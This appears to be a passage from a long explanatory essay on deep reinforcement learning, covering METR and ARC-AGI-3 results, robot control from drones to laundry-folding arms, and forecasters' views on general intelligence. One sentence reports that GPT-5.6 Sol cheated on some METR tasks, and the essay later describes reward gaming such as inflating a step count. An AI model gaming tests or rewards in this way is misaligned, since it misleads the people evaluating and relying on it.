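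OpenAI's Deep Research searches the web and writes long reports. Lambert suspected that RL made the models behind such products more reliable at the separate parts of the work, such as using a browser, and that instructions then combined these parts into a long task. People still had to judge the finished report by taste. If Lambert was right, good results on long tasks need not mean that RL can do the harder job of connecting a distant reward with an early decision.

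### Results in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March 2026 reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects the trend. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

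By May 2026 the models had nearly reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR also did not consider its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because the model had cheated in some attempts, and counting those as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. This kind of cheating is the same problem seen in the boat that circled for power-ups.

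METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can score, so they favour the abilities that RLVR trains most directly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests something closer to what XLand's designers wanted. Its tasks are small interactive games whose rules and goals the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July.

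In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games, and 99.9% with different software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The lower score is the fairer comparison with other models. The improvement suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in keeping track of earlier observations. Either result is strong evidence that systems built on language models can learn unfamiliar games, although the games are much simpler than most jobs.

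These scores result from the combination of pretraining, supervised examples, RL, longer reasoning and surrounding software, and the companies do not disclose how much of the improvement is due to RL. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased RL computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3, but that figure does not measure how much RL improved the scores. Even RL's exact share of computation would be a poor guide to its contribution, since R1-Zero's RL used less than 4% as much computation as its pretraining and multiplied its AIME score by five.

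## 2023 to 2026: control of real machines

Language models output discrete tokens, so their progress is only indirect evidence for the continuous-control argument. A machine with motors is a more direct test because its actions are voltages, thrusts or joint positions. If deep RL can solve any continuous control task, it should be able to learn anything the machine can physically do.

### A drone that raced champions

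A racing drone is a small four-rotor aircraft that can exceed 100 kilometres an hour. Its pilot wears a headset and steers by video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) presented Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions on a real track. The champions had a week to practise. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates.

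Swift's perception software finds the gates in the camera images and compares them with a map of the track. It combines the result with motion-sensor readings to estimate the drone's position, orientation and speed. A small network turns the estimate into four numbers: the total thrust and the rate of rotation around each of three axes. Only this network learned by RL, and it trained in a simulator. The reward combined progress towards the next gate with a bonus for keeping that gate in view, because seeing it makes the position estimate more accurate.

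The real drone did not respond to commands exactly as the simulated one did, and its position estimates were noisier. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore flew it round the track while external cameras measured its exact movements. They used this small amount of data to model both kinds of error, added the errors to the simulator and trained the policy further.

Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Fifteen wins in 25 races aren't enough to show that Swift was the better racer, since a system equally matched with the pilots would win at least that many about 21% of the time. But Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second faster than the best human time. In a 2019 competition, the two best autonomous drones had taken almost twice as long as a professional pilot.

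Swift and the pilots had different advantages. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, and could measure accelerations that they could not feel, but its camera delivered only a quarter as many frames per second as theirs. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision with a gate or the other drone. Unlike the pilots, Swift had not trained to recover from crashes, took no account of its opponent and could fail if the lighting changed.

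### From simulator to machine

Most successful RL controllers for physical machines follow much the same recipe:

1. Engineers build a simulator fast enough to supply a huge amount of experience.
2. They vary its physics at random, as OpenAI did for the Rubik's cube hand.
3. They write a shaped reward, which gives credit for partial progress.
4. They transfer the policy to the machine, sometimes after correcting the simulator with real measurements.

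Let φ stand for the properties of one simulated machine, such as its mass, its friction and the delay in its motors. With random physics, training maximises

E_φ [ J(π, φ) ]

where J is the expected return and the average runs over all the simulated machines. A wide range makes it more likely that the real machine resembles one of them, but a policy without memory then needs one way of moving that works for every φ, which may be slow and cautious. A policy with memory can infer φ from how the machine has just responded. Swift relied mainly on measured corrections to its simulator.

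DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center applied a similar method to a tokamak, a machine that confines extremely hot plasma with magnetic fields for research on fusion power. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues reported that one network had set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes, and once held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. The network had trained entirely in simulation. This tokamak can sustain a plasma for about three seconds and then needs about 15 minutes to cool, so collecting an hour of experience on it would take 300 hours.

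Engineers could already control plasmas with separately designed controllers. RL replaced these with one network and made it easier to request a new plasma shape. This worked because physicists have good equations for how the coils affect the plasma, and a program can calculate at every moment how far the plasma is from the desired shape.

Walking robots benefited most from faster simulators. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Nvidia simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor. Training took less than four minutes for flat ground and about 20 for uneven ground, and the policy worked on a physical robot. In 2023 Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues at Berkeley trained a transformer in simulation that could make a full-sized humanoid robot walk outdoors without further training. Its input included recent observations and actions, which let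 it adapt to the ground. These policies follow commands for speed and direction, so a person or another program still decides where the robot goes.

### Humanoids with hands

Walking becomes much harder to learn when the robot also has hands. *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 27 simulated tasks for a humanoid with two dexterous hands. Twelve involve moving around, such as walking, climbing stairs and running over hurdles, and 15 involve handling objects, such as unloading a truck or wiping a window. The policy outputs 61 numbers at each step. It receives exact joint and object positions from the simulator, so it doesn't need to interpret images.

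Sferrazza and colleagues tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and SAC on every task for about 48 hours each, and PPO on four tasks. All the methods fell short of the success threshold on most tasks and did especially poorly on those with objects. The agents learned slowly even when they only had to walk.

The hands were a large part of the problem, though walking hardly uses them. When Sferrazza and colleagues held the hand controls fixed, which left 19 numbers to choose, the agents learned to walk much sooner. Other failures came from limited exploration. On the hurdles task, the robot learned to run at the right speed and then brace for hitting the hurdle, which kept the episode going, but it never discovered jumping.

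Dividing a task between two policies helped. Sferrazza and colleagues used PPO to train one policy to move one hand to any requested point, with 32,768 simulations running in parallel. Training took 36 hours of computing and covered 2 billion steps, or about 15 months of movement at 50 steps a second. A second policy then learned where to send the hand. With this arrangement, DreamerV3 pushed a box to its target with a very high success rate. A similar pair of policies brought both hands close to a package but struggled to lift it.

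Some of the original failures were due to slow data collection. In 2025 Younggyo Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues published FastTD3, a descendant of DDPG that uses parallel simulation and large batches of experience. It solved a range of HumanoidBench tasks, though not the whole benchmark, in less than three hours on one graphics processor. Plain RL could therefore do more than the 2024 results suggested.

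The survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) described the combination of walking and handling objects as "still in its infancy" compared with either walking or working at a table. Some researchers use demonstrations to make this combination easier. *HumanoidMimicGen* (2026) uses a planning program to generate examples of whole-body movement for a policy to learn from, and tests the approach on nine simulated tasks. It describes how a small error in where the robot stands can put an object out of reach.

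### Learning on the machine itself

An agent that learns on its own hardware does not need a simulator, but it can't speed up time or easily run thousands of copies. Google's QT-Opt (2018) is an early large-scale example. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that it was trained on more than 580,000 real grasps. Irpan and Jang were on the team. QT-Opt learned a good policy for picking up objects, a skill that takes a few seconds and whose outcome a robot can check itself.

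John Carmack is the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*. His company, Keen Technologies, pointed a camera at an Atari screen and used motors to move a real joystick. In his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), Carmack argued that researchers had made Atari unrealistically easy by treating it as a turn-based game, which pauses until the agent acts. On physical equipment, the game continues while the agent calculates, and each action takes effect after a delay.

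Older RL methods still worked fairly well with this delay. Many newer ones, which learn from less experience, failed because they made predictions as if actions took effect at once. The motors and joysticks also broke. Carmack was surprised that the trickiest part was reliably reading the score, which the agent needed for its reward. In a simulator, the program can look up the score directly.

By 2026 the company had a sturdier version. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Carmack and Richard Sutton, describes a robot and game display that together cost less than $1,000. The display shows the reward as a pattern that a camera can easily read. The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after the screen changes, roughly a human reaction time, not counting the time the network takes to compute.

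Agents learned six games on this equipment, with four or five runs per game. Each run took five to six hours, for a total of about 145 hours, and none needed human intervention. However, a policy could perform much worse when conditions differed slightly from those in which it had learned. Javed and colleagues concluded that robots need to keep adapting on their own hardware.

The experiment shows that delay and wear need not prevent learning, provided that people build reliable equipment and a reward the system can read. It does not test fine motor control, because the agent only picks one of 18 actions and the motors then move the joystick to a preprogrammed position.

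As a harder test, Carmack suggested asking a dancing humanoid robot to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure game. He also wondered whether a language model could learn to play well in an environment absent from its training data. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it can in small games, but those games wait for the player's move and don't require using a joystick.

### Networks that stop learning

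Agents that keep learning can also lose earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Carmack noted that when an agent mastered one game and then spent a long time on others, it played almost at random on returning to the first. Loss of plasticity is a separate problem, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect first with photographs. A network learned to distinguish two kinds of object, then two others, and so on through thousands of pairs. On early pairs it classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th pair it did little better than a linear network, and sometimes worse, although the pairs had not become harder.

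They then trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk with PPO and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO learned well until the first change and did worse after each later one. Even when the friction stayed the same, performance could rise for about 3 million steps and then collapse, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive and its weights had grown steadily.

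Dohare and colleagues largely solved the problem in these experiments with continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values during training. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, it kept the ant learning. The failure therefore comes from the usual training methods, not from neural networks in general.

Most deployed systems avoid the problem by freezing their weights after training. AdA used its memory to adapt to tasks within the range of its training while its weights stayed frozen, but an agent that has to learn unfamiliar skills over many years may need to change its weights.

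### Robot foundation models

By 2025 the leading approach to teaching robots to handle objects began with imitation. Companies now have people operate robots by remote control to collect the data that Zaremba's team had lacked. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, used tens of thousands of hours of such demonstrations, covering many tasks and kinds of robot.

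Their model is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It starts from Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, already trained on text and images. A second network with 860 million parameters generates short sequences of joint positions, 50 per second. This network learns to turn random noise into a plausible movement, so it can choose between several good ways of gripping a shirt, where a simpler network might average them into a bad one.

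Imitation has two well-known weaknesses. The robot makes small mistakes that lead to situations absent from the demonstrations, where it makes larger ones. It also cannot be expected to outperform the people it copies. Amin and colleagues used RL to address both problems, with a method called RECAP. Its reward is −1 for every time step until the task is finished, with a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt. The method has four steps:

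1. The robot attempts the task. People record whether it succeeded, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value network learns from all the recordings to predict the return from each moment, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining.
3. The program calculates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better things went than the value network had predicted, and labels the action good or bad. Human corrections always count as good.
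4. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works, its instruction includes the "good" label.

Over N steps, the advantage is

A = (rewards over the N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

If the value network predicts 100 more steps before a shirt is folded, and ten steps later predicts only 80, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the prediction. The last step of RECAP closely resembles Jang's proposal to train on good and bad behaviour and then ask for the good kind.

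Amin and colleagues compared the final policy with one fine-tuned on demonstrations for the same task. Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and others assembled boxes for use in a factory.

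The T-shirt and shorts task isolates the effect of RL, because no one corrected the robot during practice. Two rounds of 300 attempts increased successful folds per hour by 50%. With a limit of 200 seconds per attempt, this was at most about 33 hours of practice, compared with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. In another test, the policy at first often folded a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

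RL was therefore a small part of the training but had a large effect on reliability, as in R1-Zero. The robots still needed people to judge their attempts, reset the scene and, for some tasks, correct mistakes. Amin and colleagues also acknowledge that exploration relied on random variation and human help, which was adequate only because the robot already behaved sensibly.

### From specialists to a generalist

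RECAP produced a separate model for each task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) presented a single model for many tasks, robots and homes. The model learned by imitation from demonstrations, videos of people, failed attempts and recordings of robots that had trained with RL. Each robot recording could carry labels for speed, quality and mistakes, so the model could learn from poor attempts without copying them when asked for good work. A separate image generator could also show it what the scene should look like a few moments later.

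Physical Intelligence reported that this model matched the earlier RL specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. Like Gato, it had learned by imitating recordings of specialists. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it also folded T-shirts 80% of the time on a type of robot for which the company had no folding data. Experienced operators did about as well on their first attempts with that robot.

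Its performance on new tasks was less clear. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that a robot using an air fryer succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% with instructions from a person. It could not carry out a long task, such as making toast, from a single command. The Decoder found that the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, so loading one with a sweet potato was not entirely new.

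Exame notes that the field has no widely accepted benchmark, which makes such claims hard to check. RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks, is one attempt at a common test. 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026), a Chinese news item that reads much like a company announcement, reports a top score in December 2026 of 36.05 for average success rate, presumably out of 100. If that is right, even the leading model failed most attempts.

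Adapting a model to a new use still takes data. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026), Physical Intelligence announced a service that lets developers upload recordings from their own robots and fine-tune the company's latest models. Kyle Vedder, who worked on the 2026 generalist, predicts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robotics will shift towards RL as language models did, with large-scale imitation first and then RL in simulations built from real scenes. Those simulations would have to reproduce cloth and liquids accurately enough for skills practised in them to transfer to real robots.

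### Where control has been solved

| Class of task | Solved in simulation? | Solved on hardware? | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing a drone on a known track | Yes | Yes, at champion level | Simulator, shaped reward, track map, flight data |
| Shaping a plasma | Yes | Yes, for a few seconds at a time | Simulator, reward for the desired shape |
| Walking on legs | Yes | Largely | Fast simulator, random physics, shaped reward |
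| Turning a Rubik's cube in one hand | Largely | Partly, with 20% to 60% success | Simulator, random physics, reward, solution to the puzzle |
| Walking while handling objects | Partly | Not in general | Simulator, shaped reward, separately trained skills or demonstrations |
| Folding laundry, making espresso, assembling boxes | Practice took place on real robots | Mostly, on the tasks tested | Demonstrations, success labels, resets, some corrections |
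| Long household tasks from one command | No | No | Demonstrations, step-by-step instructions |
| Learning Atari games through a camera and joystick | Yes, without the physical equipment | Yes, for six games | Readable reward, preprogrammed joystick movements |

RL from random weights has worked best for flight, plasma control and walking, where engineers can simulate the machine accurately and write a formula that measures progress at every moment. Cloth is hard to simulate, and it is hard to write a formula that measures progress in folding a shirt, so laundry robots start from demonstrations and use RL to become faster and more reliable.

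The number of motors does not explain this difference. Extra controls did slow learning in HumanoidBench, but the laundry robot has fewer controls than the tokamak. Its two six-jointed arms and simple grippers require 14 numbers at each step, while the tokamak requires 19 voltages. As with language, RL needs a workable starting policy when the reward cannot guide it in small steps, and people still have to provide that policy for most household tasks.

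## What forecasters made of the evidence

Since 2013 deep RL agents have mastered one game or machine after another, while the systems with the widest abilities were trained on text first. Forecasters have disagreed about what this means for general intelligence. Their predictions depend largely on whether they think the agents lacked suitable tasks, enough computation or a better way of learning.

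### Environments and horizons

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that training environments could limit progress as much as computing power or algorithms. If many environments push a learning agent towards general intelligence, designers can pick almost any rich one. If few do, agents will usually get stuck with narrow skills that no small change improves. Ngo took the second possibility seriously because chess, Go and StarCraft had each looked like a test of general intelligence until a program mastered it with skills that did not transfer to other tasks.

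Critics replied that a lack of simulators had not held back work on Go, and that agents still struggled with the environments they had. Ngo accepted that his claim was weaker for 2020 than for the decades to come. He asked whether researchers with 10,000 times the computation and algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to train on. Steven Byrnes thought GPT-3 was a partial answer. He argued that human text was already rich enough to teach a wide range of concepts, and that GPT-3 was held back by its architecture.

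Both were partly right. Pretraining on text supplied a breadth that no designed environment had, but RL on the pretrained models then needed tasks with checkable answers, and people had to build those tasks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies whose environments taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel.

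Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" put the emphasis on computation. It estimated when developers could afford to train a model that would transform the economy, with the human brain as a guide to the model's size. In simplified form, the computation needed is

C = F × H × N

where F is the computation the model uses per second of experience, N is the number of training examples, and H is the horizon, the seconds of experience needed to get useful feedback on one example. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second. A business decision might have one of months.

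Raising the horizon H from one second to one day multiplies C by 86,400. This delays the forecast by about eight years if the computation developers can afford grows fourfold each year. Cotra spread her estimate over horizons from seconds to years and arrived at a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because short-horizon training now seemed more likely to be enough.

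Later results support that change. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours. The RL stage, though, again requires the large amount of computation per reward that Cotra described, because a model may write 100,000 tokens before it receives one reward.

### XLand and EfficientZero

In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called DeepMind's XLand agents the GPT-1 of goal-directed agents. GPT-1 was the small 2018 model that began the series leading to GPT-3. He expected an equivalent of GPT-3 two papers later, given much more computation. At the time he put the chance of human-level general intelligence by 2030 at 50%.

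The XLand agents could have been made much larger. An outside estimate put them at about 3.5 million parameters, fewer than a fruit fly has synapses. A sceptical reader objected that the agents faced only new arrangements of objects, whereas people often have to learn how an unfamiliar part of the world works, as a Bronze Age blacksmith had to learn about metals.

AdA, DeepMind's 2023 follow-up, partly met this objection because its agent had to discover hidden rules. The agent was also about 150 times the estimated size of the first agents, whereas GPT-3 was about 1,500 times the size of GPT-1. But the agents that later handled the widest range of tasks were developed from pretrained language models. Kokotajlo correctly expected much more general agents but was wrong about where they would come from.

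In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a different result, from an agent called EfficientZero. The agent learned each of a set of Atari games from about two hours of play and beat the human score on the median game. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected AI to advance in sudden leaps. Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected fairly smooth progress wherever many people were working hard on a problem.

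EfficientZero builds on MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search through possible moves. MuZero's model learned only from rewards, estimated values and the choice of moves. EfficientZero's model was also trained to predict the network's encoding of the next screen. That encoding contains at least a few hundred numbers, so the model could learn far more from each step than from a single reward.

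Yudkowsky suggested that such a jump would refute Christiano's view, because it came in the line of research he considered closest to general intelligence. Gwern Branwen had estimated that the most efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much play to do as well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain would not be astonishing. Few people had worked on learning Atari games from so little play, and MuZero had never held the record for it. Combining the record-holder's prediction method with MuZero's search was bound to help.

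Christiano also said he would be really surprised if EfficientZero became a crucial ingredient in making deep RL work for robots, a problem that much larger teams were already working on. So far he has been right. The racing drone and the walking robots relied on fast simulators, and the laundry robots relied on demonstrations.

Yudkowsky's own prediction is harder to check. He would not be surprised if general intelligence came, as EfficientZero did, from a line of research that few people had worked on since a prototype two years earlier. Many people now work on language models, but that counts against his prediction only if those models lead to general intelligence.

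### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicted that agents would soon learn mostly from their own interactions with the world. They argued that useful human data is running out and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made, while the data an agent generates through experience improves as the agent does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs, generated 100 million more through RL and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

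They concede that earlier RL agents never moved from simulators with precise rewards to open-ended real-world problems. They propose basing rewards on measurements of the world. If a user asks to get fitter, a network could turn heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and change the formula when the user is dissatisfied.

*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post that supports Silver and Sutton's general direction, objects that they do not explain which observations should become rewards. This gap is serious because an agent could raise a step count without making anyone fitter, much as the boat in the racing game collected power-ups without finishing the race. The user's complaints would correct only the tricks the user noticed.

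Silver and Sutton also come close to the premise about movement, observing that animals communicate through the same senses and muscles they use for everything else, whereas language models have a special channel for text. Sutton went further in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia. He argued that no animal learns from worked examples, because nobody can show it how to twitch its muscles. A pupil who is told that the capital of France is Paris still has to discover how to pronounce "Paris".

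One of the hosts replied that squirrels are brilliant at jumping but cannot prove theorems, which people learn to do at school. Sutton considered school a tiny and recent part of learning. His point about muscles is sound, but it explains only how the pupil says "Paris", not how the pupil learned the answer from the teacher.

Both men now run companies based on these ideas. Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain why their firm, Sequoia, invested. The company plans a "superlearner" that will acquire everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, without pretraining. The investment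 is not evidence that the company will succeed, but if it does, that will be the most direct support yet for the argument that reward alone can lead to general intelligence.

In July, Nichols (2026) reported in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Sutton had left John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Javed told Sequoia that this is impossible with current technology, because just storing the parameters would probably take more than 20 watts.

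Oak Lab does not share Ineffable's objection to pretraining. Javed accepts any amount of it, provided the weights keep changing afterwards. He and Sutton base this view on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent. An agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in.

They distrust simulators for the same reason. When a host mentioned that newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it took to build and correct the simulators. He wants the agent to learn its own simulator and correct the simulator's errors itself.

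Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The proposed cure would give each weight its own learned step size, so that most weights hardly move when the network trains on a new example, and would use continual backpropagation to keep adding fresh units. The published tests of continual backpropagation used far smaller networks than the one Oak Lab wants to build. Javed said that developers could not add these methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch, accepting worse results at first.

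### A different algorithm

Byrnes expects general intelligence to depend on an algorithm that is still missing. In 2022 he predicted that it would come from brain-like model-based RL. Such an agent would learn a model of the world, use it to think through ideas and plans, and act on them. He expected language models to remain much less capable.

He also expected little warning. He thought this kind of agent might become dangerous within a couple of years of becoming the main focus of AI research, or immediately, and he found ten years implausibly long. A method that few people work on can improve quickly before others notice. This resembles Yudkowsky's view of EfficientZero, and it means that a forecaster could learn little from a smooth trend in language models about when the more capable agent will arrive.

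A reader replied that developers would turn language models into agents by improving the reasoning the models write out before answering, and that they would use advances in RL to do this. The reader's prediction came true with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Byrnes could still be right that another method will overtake language models, but language models have gone further than he expected.

The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet* groups LeCun with Sutton among researchers who consider language models a dead end and doubt that more graphics processors will help. But the two disagree about the alternative, so a stall in language models would not by itself favour deep RL. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict the world mainly by observing it, and then plan with those predictions. He gives RL only a minor role, whereas Sutton considers trial and error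 central.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 challenge the view that language models are a dead end. Sutton and Javed can answer that the model's weights did not change while it played.

### More RL on pretrained models

Some researchers at DeepMind, and many at OpenAI and Anthropic, believe that language models still have a lot of room to improve, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The best evidence for this view is that, since 2024, pretraining followed by RL has repeatedly produced abilities that critics expected to require something new.

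In 2025 some optimists expected a sudden jump in AI progress, because companies had so far trained on poor RL environments and would soon have good ones. Ryan Greenblatt doubted this in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He argued that the steady trend in AI already consists of many advances that each seem revolutionary to the people working on them. Better environments had probably driven much of the previous year's progress, so they would have to keep improving just to keep AI on trend. Putting more effort into environments would also take it away from other work that was nearly as useful.

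Greenblatt counted perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale and generative pretraining. That suggests about one a decade, so he did not rule out another.

Greenblatt extrapolated that within three years models would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes, this requires a doubling about every six and a half months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours six months after GPT-5, which implies a doubling every three and a half months. Early progress was therefore faster than Greenblatt had extrapolated, though two models are too few to establish a new trend and the estimates for long tasks are uncertain. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this progress came from better environments.

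Patel saw the same spending on environments as a sign that general intelligence is not close. He argued that there is little point in training models on each piece of software beforehand if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they will not, they still lack a basic human ability. He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared paying experts to write training examples to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which companies paid experts to turn their knowledge into rules.

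Robotics provides Patel's clearest example. A person can learn to operate an existing robot by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is already good enough for useful work. Yet companies have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach robots to fold laundry. He concluded that the robots lack a good learning algorithm.

He also described a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because people are valuable when nobody has to build a training program for every small part of their job, and the next laboratory may prepare its slides differently.

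One answer is that a company can train a skill once and copy it to every user. Patel agreed for common tools such as browsers, but thought most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company. Another answer is that RL only has to produce an excellent AI researcher, which can then work out how to learn from experience. Patel found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. This objection is weaker than his first, because an engineer can design a machine that does things the engineer cannot. His comparison also leaves out the intermediate case in which models learn some things on the job and companies train them for the rest.

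Patel expects general intelligence within a decade or two, defining it roughly as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge work. He thinks companies will make useful progress on learning after deployment well before that, but that it could take another five to ten years to match people at it.

Like Ord, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, contrasted broad but shallow pretraining with deep but narrow RL. He argued that RLVR makes RL work reliably for many skills, but that people still choose each one. He therefore did not expect general intelligence between 2026 and 2028 unless models began to run RLVR on themselves to add new skills, or someone found another general form of RL.

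Nesov thought that after about 2029, companies might have enough computation to reward models for reasoning that helps them predict ordinary text. Every page would then become an RL task, and nobody would have to choose which skills to train. Another reader objected that a larger pretrained model would probably predict text better for the same computation, since it can learn directly from each correct word instead of sampling its reasoning and waiting for a reward. Nesov replied that the method might let models learn more from a limited supply of text.

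The experiments of Cheng and colleagues fit Nesov's description only in part, since skill gained in one subject sometimes carried over to another.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, worked on an early project to train agents to use a computer through its keyboard and mouse. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said the project had come far too early, because agents that typed at random almost never earned a reward and had no language model to start from. He also criticized current RL, comparing it to sucking supervision through a straw, because it grades a long chain of reasoning by a single final result. He put general intelligence about a decade away, partly because models could not keep learning. R1-Zero's gains in mathematics weaken his criticism of learning from final results, but not his point about continued learning.

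### The quantities in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to four quantities that nobody has measured well.

The total cost of building environments depends on how much training transfers between skills. Greenblatt thought that a leading AI company could reasonably spend $1 billion on environments, enough for 10 million at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Suppose the economy requires a million distinct skills and an environment for each costs $1,000. Without any transfer, $1 billion covers them all. If training one skill also brings nine others up to standard, $100 million is enough. If Patel is right that most skills are specific to one workplace, there might be 100 million of them, and without transfer their environments would cost $100 billion. At $1 billion a year, building them would take a century, and many of the jobs would have changed by then.

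Research on transfer does not settle which case is closest, because results were much more encouraging for XLand than for language models trained on mathematics.

The cost could fall if models built the environments. Greenblatt guessed that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environment. To do this mostly by itself, a model might need to be able to complete 24-hour tasks with 80% reliability, which he expected in about three years. He thought less capable models would help earlier and progress would speed up gradually.

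Environments also have to be worth what they cost to build. Greenblatt estimated that training on one hard software task might take 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each, or $10 to $1,000 in computation. A developer could reasonably spend a similar amount on building the task, and more if several models will train on it.

The third quantity is how much models improve with more RL computation. Patel relied on Ord's estimate that a gain as large as the step between GPT generations would take about a million times as much RL computation. If affordable computation grows fourfold a year, that increase would take about ten years. If better methods reduced the requirement to a thousandfold, it would take about five. Patel wrote that RLVR had no well-fitted public trend, but Khatri and colleagues had already published one for mathematics. They also got gains from better methods, so Ord's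 estimate need not hold for future training.

Learning after deployment could change a forecast most, because it would reduce the need for special training environments. Whether it does depends on how few attempts an agent needs. Physical Intelligence's laundry robot practised folding 600 times to become 50% faster at a task it could already do. An accountant closes a company's monthly books 12 times a year, so an agent that needed 600 attempts would take 50 years. If it could learn from a few attempts and a colleague's corrections, as a new employee does, it could train on the job.

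Even then, progress might not accelerate suddenly. Patel expects the first successful method to be limited and competitors to copy it soon. He also expects diminishing returns from combining what many copies of a model learn, since the thousandth AI consultant will meet fewer new situations than the first. Nesov thought early versions might adapt a model to its current job only as shallowly as pretraining does. That would make models much more useful and could put many people out of work, but it would not bring general intelligence closer unless models could also acquire deep new skills by themselves.
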